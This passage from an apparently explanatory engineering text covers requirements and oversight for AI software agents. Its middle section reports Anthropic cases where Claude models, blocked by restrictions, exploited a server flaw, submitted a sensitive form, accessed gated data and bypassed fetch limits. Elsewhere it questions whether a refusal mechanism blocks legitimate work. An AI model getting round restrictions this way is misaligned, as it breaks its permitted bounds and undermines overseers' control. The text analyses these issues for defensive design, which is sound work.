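| 0.8 or above | Yes or no | Hand over to a person or start an emergency procedure |

Regret "dominates" because a high regret index forces a protective response even when there is no surprise. This matters if a frozen sensor keeps reporting that everything is normal.

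In the paper's example, a resident takes 15 seconds to acknowledge a prompt instead of the expected 5, so L is 3. With R at 0.2 and A at 0.1, S is 1.58. After two prompts, with trust at 0.8, the index is 0.27. After five prompts, with trust at 0.6, the index is 0.56, and the program may still continue.

Trust falls by at most 5% per action, so it could reach those values only if earlier actions had already reduced it. If trust starts at 1 and the resident keeps responding in the same way, the index first reaches 0.6 at the ninth prompt and 0.8 at the tenth. With the stricter settings that Almohammadi and colleagues suggest for life-critical uses, protective action begins at the fourth prompt. Waiting that long may be acceptable when a resident misses a vitamin pill, but not when a resident has fallen.

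A more basic problem is that the paper defines regret by comparing the outcome of an action with that of a better alternative, but the index's formula includes neither outcome. The formula measures how often the program has prompted someone and how reluctantly they have responded, so the index is a better measure of the user's impatience than of danger. For example, if a program pays a forged invoice without consulting anyone, its index stays low because it sends no prompts and receives no refusals.

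Almohammadi and colleagues tested the mechanism in 100 simulated runs of 100 steps each, in which the user resisted a prompt at 70% of steps and something surprising happened at 20%. When the sensor was frozen, none of the runs with the full mechanism ended in what they call silent failure, compared with 96% of those that relied on surprise alone. The full mechanism also intervened after an average of 4.1 steps instead of 72. This comparison is weak evidence, because a mechanism that depends entirely on a sensor is bound to do badly when that sensor freezes. The reported absence of false alarms is equally weak evidence, because they count an intervention as a false alarm only if it occurs below the index's own threshold. They acknowledge that they did not measure how often the mechanism interrupts a safe action.

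A second test used AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for software agents. The researchers applied the mechanism to existing records from 208 scenarios. The refusal rate rose from 84.1% to 90.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 95.5% to 100% for GPT-OSS-120B. For five other models, which had refused less than 7% of the tasks, the rate changed by at most 0.6 percentage points. Almohammadi and colleagues conclude that the mechanism strengthens safety training but cannot replace it.

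That conclusion is plausible, but the models were not all graded the same way. For the two that improved, the results table indicates that not using the harmful tools counted as refusing. For the other five, a program searched chat replies for phrases such as "I refuse", and counted "I do not have access to those tools" as compliance. The difference between the two groups may therefore come partly from the grading. The paper also reports no tests on harmless tasks, so it is unclear how much legitimate work the mechanism would have stopped.

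Since AgentHarm has no waiting user, the researchers replaced the response time L with a score for the type of harm, such as 9.5 for cybercrime, 6 for fraud and 4 for copyright. Someone therefore has to recognise the type of harm before calculating the index. The mechanism also reacts slowly. If R and A are zero and each tool use counts as a prompt, the index reaches 0.6 at the second tool use for cybercrime, the fifth for fraud and the seventh for copyright. A fraud completed in three tool uses would be over before the mechanism reacted.

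The general design is more convincing than this formula. Engineers can decide before release which obstacles a software agent may resolve alone, and ordinary code can enforce that decision. For the invoice program, they could base their decision on the size of a payment, whether the company can reverse it, and whether the supplier is new. All three are available before payment and don't depend on anyone's annoyance.

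### When a restriction becomes an obstacle to the task

Any such limit will sometimes stop a software agent from completing its task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes what its Claude models sometimes did when they met a restriction. The cases fall into four categories: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, accessing data that required a token or a fee, and bypassing limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

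According to a Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), the cases described in detail arose during ordinary work such as searching the web, analysing scientific data and filling in forms. In most of them, a model that could not finish the task as instructed worked around the restriction instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls persistence.

A blocked page is a hard case for obstacle analysis because it serves one goal and obstructs another. The engineers use it as a countermeasure to protect an Avoid goal, such as "the software agent does not access data without permission". It also meets the definition of an obstacle to collecting the data, since that task fails if the block holds. A software agent that finds another way to the data is doing what engineers do when they substitute one goal for another, but it is bypassing their safeguard.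 A more capable model can make this worse because it may find alternatives that a weaker one would miss.

One remedy is to change the task so that stopping counts as a valid result:

TaskGiven ⇒ ◊ (Done ∨ ReportedBlocked)

The software agent must eventually finish the task or report that a restriction prevented it from doing so. A restriction then no longer prevents the agent from meeting this goal. Engineers have to include the goal in the tests and training as well as the prompt, because a score that counts only finished tasks still treats an accurate report as a failure. An agent could also meet the goal by reporting every task as blocked without attempting it, so engineers need to check the reports.

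Anthropic thinks that stating the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries more clearly might have prevented some of the cases. But people give models ambiguous tasks every day, so the company also relies on several layers of protection, including training and classifiers that detect problems. It also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had checked its security and monitoring. Only this last measure makes it impossible for the same thing to happen to a real website during an evaluation, but the evaluations lose the realism of the live internet.

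An oversight goal for such actions also needs a deadline. Without one, someone who noticed a wrongly submitted form months later would still have met the goal, even though the recipient might already have acted on the form.

Engineers need rates as well as examples to estimate how likely such behaviour is, and these rates can differ widely between models. In the AgentHarm records that Almohammadi and colleagues used, Claude Haiku 4.5 on its own failed to refuse 15.9% of the harmful tasks, compared with 4.5% for GPT-OSS-120B.

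A company would have to measure how often its own model tries to bypass a payment limit, because this is different from carrying out a harmful request. If a limit blocks 100 payments a month, the company should expect about one attempt a month from a model that tries to work around 1% of the blocks, and about ten from a model that tries to work around 10%. A developer who switches to a cheaper model may keep the same goals, prompt and obstacle tree, but has to replace the probabilities.

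### From goal to requirements for the invoice program

Suppose the company receives 2,000 invoices a month. The software agent may pay up to €1,000 without asking, and a clerk must approve anything larger. The engineers write three goals:

- **Correct payments:** Paid ⇒ Owed
- **Timely payments:** Owed ⇒ ◊≤30 days (Paid ∨ ReportedBlocked)
- **Oversight:** (Paid ∧ Over€1,000) ⇒ Approved

Software cannot observe whether the company owes money, so the engineers have to replace "owed" with a condition it can check, just as the plane's software used the wheels to detect landing. They assume that the company owes an invoice exactly when the invoice matches an order and a delivery record and the company has not already paid it. The software agent must propose only payments that pass this test, and the clerk must approve only those that do. A separate payment service, written in ordinary code, carries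 out the proposals.

The engineers then negate each statement and look for causes:

| Obstacle | Countermeasure | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| An invoice matches an order but names a fraudster's bank account | Pay only into accounts listed in the supplier register | Payment service |
| The model misreads an invoice and proposes the wrong amount | Compare the proposed amount with the order and reject any difference | Payment service |
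| The clerk approves without comparing the documents | Show the invoice, order and delivery record together, and include a few planted errors to measure how many the clerk notices | Approval screen and finance manager |
| A limit blocks a payment, and the software agent tries another route | Give only the payment service access to the bank, and count "reported as blocked" as a completed task | Payment service and the developers of the software agent |
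| Nobody notices a wrong payment | Compare the bank statement with the orders every working day | Accountant |

The countermeasures also need obstacle analysis. The register protects the company only if its entries are correct, and a fraudster may write to announce a "new" bank account. The engineers therefore add an expectation that an employee confirms every change by calling a number already on file. The software agent must also not be able to edit the register, the orders or the delivery records, because otherwise it could make a wrong payment pass the test.

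After these changes, the oversight goal depends less on the trained model. Whatever the model proposes, no payment above €1,000 leaves without an approval, provided that the payment service works as specified and no other program can reach the bank. Engineers can check both conditions by reading the code and the access permissions. The planted errors are needed because this check can't show whether the clerk examines a payment before approving it.

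The goal of correct payments is harder to achieve. Suppose 1% of invoices still contain errors that the automatic checks miss, such as a charge for goods that were recorded as delivered but never arrived. If 200 of the 2,000 invoices exceed the limit and errors are equally common among large and small ones, the clerk sees 2 wrong invoices a month and the other 18 go through without review. Those 18 cost the company at most €18,000, less whatever the accountant recovers.

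Lowering the limit to €100 might send 1,500 invoices a month to the clerk, about 75 per working day instead of 10. The most the company could lose without review would fall to €500 (5 invoices of up to €100 each). But the clerk would have less time for each document and might miss the large errors the limit was meant to catch. The engineers can measure this by planting errors at both workloads, and the finance director can then decide which loss the company would rather risk.
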